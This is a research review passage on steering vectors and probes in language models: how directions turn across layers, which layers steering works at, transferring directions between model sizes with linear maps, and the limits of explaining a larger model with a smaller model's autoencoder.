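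### How a direction turns with depth

A common way to find a steering direction is to average a model's activations over texts that show a behaviour and subtract the average over texts that don't. Call this difference d(l) at the input of layer l. Because every layer adds its contribution to the stream,

d(l+1) = d(l) + e(l)

where e(l) is the difference between layer l's average contributions to the two sets of texts.

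The stream turns slowly because each layer's contribution is short compared with the stream. The difference d can turn much faster, because most of the stream is the same for both sets of texts and cancels in the subtraction. Suppose the stream has length 100, a layer's contribution has length 10, and d has length 5. If the contributions to the two sets of texts differ by 5, at right angles to d, d turns by 45° while the stream turns by only about 6°.

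If each layer adds to d a vector r times as long as the current d, perpendicular to d and to all earlier additions, the cosine between d at one layer and d k layers later is (1 + r²)^(−k/2).

| r | 2 layers later | 4 layers later | 8 layers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

In this idealised case, a probe along the old direction can still work many layers later, because the old difference keeps its full length in the stream. A steering vector along the old direction adds only that difference, without the ones that the layers in between would have added.

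In Llama 2 13B, the truth directions for plain and negated statements were nearly opposite in earlier layers and nearly the same in later ones, so at least one must have turned by roughly 90° or more. Within one model, researchers can avoid the problem by computing a separate direction for each layer, as *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) does. Between models, a linear map fitted to the chosen target layer should help in the same way, since it converts the direction into that layer's coordinates.

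### Reading and steering at the same layers

Billa (2026) makes the most direct comparison in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, using prompts with one-word answers, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". For each of five kinds of task, Billa picked one answer and subtracted the average activations on the other prompts from the average on prompts with that answer. Adding this difference to the activations at one layer should make the chosen answer more likely on the other prompts.

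In Gemma 2 2B, a trained probe had an accuracy above 93% at every layer, while steering at early layers had no effect. Steering could also fail just two or three layers from the best one. (Billa counts layers from 0, so layer 25 is the last.)

| Task | Best layer for steering | Other layer | Effect there, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 21 | 8% |
| Sequences | 24 | 21 | 47% |
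| Arithmetic | 23 | 25 | −2% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% |
| Opposites, plurals and past tenses | 23 | 22 | 88% |
| Opposites, plurals and past tenses | 23 | 24 | 99.7% |

The last layer may be a special case, because no later layer can respond to the vector. But moving from layer 24 to layer 21 removed about half the effect for sequences and nearly all of it for analogies.

The probe's accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems if its task was to separate the same groups of prompts. Only 3 of the 348 analogy prompts have the chosen answer, so a classifier that always predicts "no" would be right 99% of the time. Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to pick the right word from the whole vocabulary, which is a much harder test. Its accuracy passed 50% at layer 1 for sequences, layer 7 for geography and layer 11 for arithmetic. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output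 matrix, did not reach 10% on these tasks until layers 19 to 22. On the other two tasks, the nonlinear network succeeded no earlier than the logit lens.

In three of the five tasks, a probe could read the answer at least ten layers before it appeared in a form that the output matrix could use. The effect of steering followed the logit lens, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.87 across the layers. This supports the idea that steering depends more on the layer, although the nonlinear probe may have worked out some answers itself, since it isn't hard to predict "Thursday" from a representation of "Wednesday".

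These tasks may exaggerate the difference. Near the end of the model, an added vector changes the output roughly as if it were multiplied directly by the output matrix. Steering there works if the vector already points towards the right word, and it needs little further computation from the remaining layers. The best layer for steering could be different for a behaviour that develops over a whole answer.

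Relative depth would find the right layer for some of these tasks but not others. For arithmetic, the logit lens peaks within two layers of the depth-matched position in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For geography, it peaks at layer 25 in all four models, which is the last layer of Gemma but six layers before the last one in Llama and Mistral. (Geography is also the one task where the peak was a poor guide to the best steering layer in Gemma.)

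### The best probe is not the best steering direction

Reading and steering can also call for different directions at the same layer. A made-up example with four texts shows why.

| Text | Shows the behaviour | Activation | First coordinate minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | (3, 2) | 1 |
| Q | Yes | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| R | No | (1, 2) | −1 |
| S | No | (−3, −2) | −1 |

The groups have averages of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ only in the first coordinate. The best probe still has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate removes noise that both coordinates share. But steering along (1, −1) would also change the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the behaviour.

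Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the group averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. In the example, w is proportional to (4 + λ, −4), so it points along the best probe when λ is near 0, and its direction approaches that of the difference of averages as λ grows.

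The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, with truthfulness and sentiment as the concepts. Each direction's strength was adjusted so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, which made the comparison fair. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of averages than the best direction for probing was. Repeating the test at ten depths gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth. This result concerns which direction is best at each layer, not how quickly steering weakens away from its best layer.

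Sadeghi and Becker also moved both probes and steering directions between the models, using layers about 0.44 of the way through each model and linear maps fitted on neutral text. They transferred probes as Lee and Kondor did, by mapping the target's activations to the source. A steering direction has to be added in the target, so they mapped it from the source to the target.

Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target's own probes. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models and two concepts). However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The percentages also measure different things, since a probe's AUC can't exceed 1 while a steering effect has no such limit. Steering directions seem to transfer less well. A poor choice of layer could explain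 this, but so could errors in the linear map, if they harm steering more than probing.

### From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved steering directions between layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B. They chose layer 33 because it had the highest SVCCA score with layer 20. Matching by relative depth would have given layer 32. The two methods differ more for GPT-2, where SVCCA matched layer 6 of the 12-layer model with layer 10 of the 24-layer model, while relative depth would give layer 12.

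The linear maps between the two models were fitted in both directions at once, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not recover the original. The steering directions were meant to make a model answer English prompts in another language. Each was the difference between the average activations on text in that language and on English text. The table gives the share of 163 answers that were in the intended language.

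| Language | 9B with its own direction | 9B with the 2B's direction | 2B with its own direction | 2B with the 9B's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 69% | 60% |

The German steering direction transferred almost fully from the 2B model to the 9B, but the Greek one hardly transferred at all. The 2B's own Greek direction worked very well at layer 20, and the 9B's worked very well at layer 33, so both layers are suitable for steering towards Greek and the failure must lie in the transfer between them. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps on web text, and languages that were more common in that text transferred better. A map fitted on very little Greek has little chance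 to learn how to transfer a Greek direction. Toxicity probes failed for the same reason when the map was fitted only on film reviews.

The 9B model's own directions barely worked for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, so the transferred directions' seemingly strong results in those languages are weak evidence of how much the transfer preserved. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suggest that the special tokens marking turns in a chat may be the cause, because the maps were not trained on them.

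In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) also mapped directions from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. They aimed to pair layers at similar relative depth, but the maps they list connect layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 20 of the 9B, at relative depths of 0.77 and 0.48. Even so, they report that transferred directions made the larger model mention dogs, continue in French or write in capitals. Starting from sparse autoencoder features worked better than starting from the 2B model's activations.

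They also used multiple-choice questions about attitudes and traits, such as openness. They steered the 9B model once with its own direction and once with the transferred one, then correlated the two runs across questions by how strongly the model preferred one answer. The average correlations for 13 traits ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. These figures are hard to interpret because the same model answers the same questions both times, so two directions with no effect would give a correlation of 1. A comparison with random directions of the same length would show how much of the agreement comes from steering.

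Their published formula also wrongly includes an offset. It transfers a direction d as Ad + p, where A is the fitted matrix and p is the offset that the map adds to every activation. A steering direction is a difference between activations, so the offset should cancel. If p is long compared with Ad, the transferred directions for different behaviours will all point in nearly the same direction. Chen and colleagues left the offset out.

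Even a real change in such answers might not carry over to behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards taking more risks. Directions based on descriptions of a risk-taking person clearly affected questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests. They had no clear effect on choices in a card game or a balloon game in any of 40 tests, although the researchers steered the same layers as for the questionnaires. A transfer study that uses only questionnaires could therefore miss that steering failed to change behaviour.

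### One direction in four Qwen3 models

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the widest range of model sizes, moving a direction from Qwen3-1.7B to models with up to 235 billion parameters. The direction makes self-doubt less frequent in a model's reasoning on mathematics problems, so the model reaches an answer sooner.

Vitenko built it with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that uses two language models to explain activations in words. A verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Vitenko trained both on layer 20 of the 1.7B model.

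The direction came from a single solution in which the model stopped 35 times to question itself, with words such as "Wait". At each of these points, the verbaliser's description ended with a prediction of what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced this prediction with one in which the solution simply continues. The reconstructor then turned both descriptions into activations, and the average difference between them became the steering direction N. During later problems, Vitenko added N at paragraph breaks:

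h′ = h + α‖h‖N

With α at 1, the added vector has the same length as the activation. With this setting, the 1.7B model generated 45.8% fewer tokens on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

For each larger model, Vitenko fitted a linear map at the depth-matched layer, using about 46,700 positions in texts that both models had processed. The results below come from 400 problems in the MATH test set.

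| Qwen3 model | Layer | α | Tokens saved | Paragraphs of doubt removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 20 of 28 | 1.00 | 30.2% | 89.4% | −2.1 |
| 8B | 26 of 36 | 0.75 | 31.9% | 92.0% | −0.1 |
| 30B-A3B | 34 of 48 | 0.75 | 30.2% | 87.9% | −0.6 |
| 235B-A22B | 67 of 94 | 1.50 | 35.1% | 91.3% | −0.8 |

The direction worked at every size tested. The similarity of the savings is less informative, because Vitenko chose α for each model to bring its savings on practice problems close to those of the 1.7B. These problems were also too easy to show much harm to accuracy, since the larger models solved about 98 to 99% of them without steering. On competition problems, steering lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 7.0 points, depending on the model.

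Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers longer, so the effect doesn't come from the map or from the size of the added vector. The transferred direction reduced token use more than a simple difference of averages computed in the larger model itself (31.9% against 26.7% in the 8B model). The two directions come from different methods, so this doesn't show that transfer improves a direction.

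### How much the layer matters for steering

Vitenko tried layers between 18 and 30 in the 8B model. Layer 18 was too weak, and layers 22 to 30 gave similar results, although Vitenko gives no figures for individual layers. That range includes layer 26, which is at the same relative depth as layer 20 in the smaller model. Since the layers around it also worked, the success of layer 26 is not evidence that it is the only counterpart of layer 20.

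This tolerance is much wider than in Billa's tasks, where three layers could make the difference between a strong effect and almost none. One possible reason is that making the model carry on with its solution doesn't require one particular word, and that Vitenko repeated the intervention at every paragraph break. The added vector was also very long. If N is at right angles to the activation, an α of 0.75 turns the activation by 37°, and an α of 1.5 turns it by 56°. Such a large change may work even at a layer far from ideal.

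In both studies, the middle of the network was too early. Layer 18 is halfway through Qwen3-8B. Billa tried to make Gemma 2 2B answer "Paris" instead of "London" and found no effect at layer 13, also the halfway point, but layer 22 worked. Sadeghi and Becker, however, steered truthfulness and sentiment at 44% of the network's depth, so the middle isn't always too early.

The evidence suggests that steering works at a narrower range of layers than probing for some one-word answers, but for a general change in style the range can cover a quarter of the network. None of these studies moved a probe and a steering direction for the same concept to every layer of a second model and compared how quickly each got worse. Sadeghi and Becker's method would suit such a test, because it already measures both with the size of the side effect held fixed.

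As with patching in Mistral-Small, a failure at the depth-matched layer doesn't show that the larger model lacks the behaviour. Researchers should try several layers, fitting a map to each, before drawing that conclusion.

### Explaining a larger model with a smaller model's tool

Training a natural language autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so Vitenko also tested whether the 1.7B model's autoencoder could explain larger models. A linear map converts the larger model's activation into the 1.7B model's coordinates. The verbaliser describes the result, the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from the description, and a second map converts that activation back to the larger model's coordinates.

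The measure is the fraction of variance explained. With every activation scaled to length 1, let u be the real activation, û the rebuilt one, and ū the average of the real ones. The score is

1 − Σ‖û − u‖² / Σ‖u − ū‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The tool scored 0.632 on the 1.7B model it was trained for. On web and chat text, it scored 0.334 for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B. Vitenko did not test it on the 235B.

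Several controls show where the information gets lost.

| Route to the larger model's activation | 8B | 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model's activation, mapped down, described, rebuilt and mapped up | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| 1.7B's activation on the same text, described, rebuilt and mapped up | 0.318 | 0.374 |
| 1.7B's activation, mapped up without a description | 0.437 | 0.500 |
| Larger model's activation, mapped down and up without a description | 0.584 | 0.686 |

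Without the description, the two maps keep much more of the activation, so most of the loss occurs when the tool puts the activation into words. In the first two rows, explaining the larger model's own activation scored less than 0.02 higher than explaining the 1.7B model's activation from the same text. The descriptions therefore seem to be mostly about the text, with little that is specific to the larger model.

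A second test supports the same conclusion. Vitenko compared how likely each model was to start doubting its work at about 964 paragraph breaks. If the descriptions reflect the larger model, they should mention doubt more often where that model is more likely than the 1.7B to doubt its work. They did so only slightly, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B. Measuring the mapped activation along N, without using the descriptions, gave correlations of 0.38 for the 8B and 0.17 for the 30B. The maps had therefore carried over information about the larger model that the descriptions left out.

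A different target layer might improve the explanations, since Vitenko tested several layers only for steering. But the layer can't be the whole problem, because the descriptions lose much of the information that the maps preserve. Steering could still work because it depends on only one direction transferring correctly, while an explanation depends on many.

Anyone using a transferred explanation tool to oversee a larger model could easily miss this failure. The descriptions would still be fluent and fit the text, because the smaller model also captures much of its meaning. They would be least reliable where the two models respond differently to a text, which is where an explanation would be most useful. A simple way to check whether the descriptions add anything is to compare them with descriptions of the smaller model's activations on the same text, as Vitenko did.
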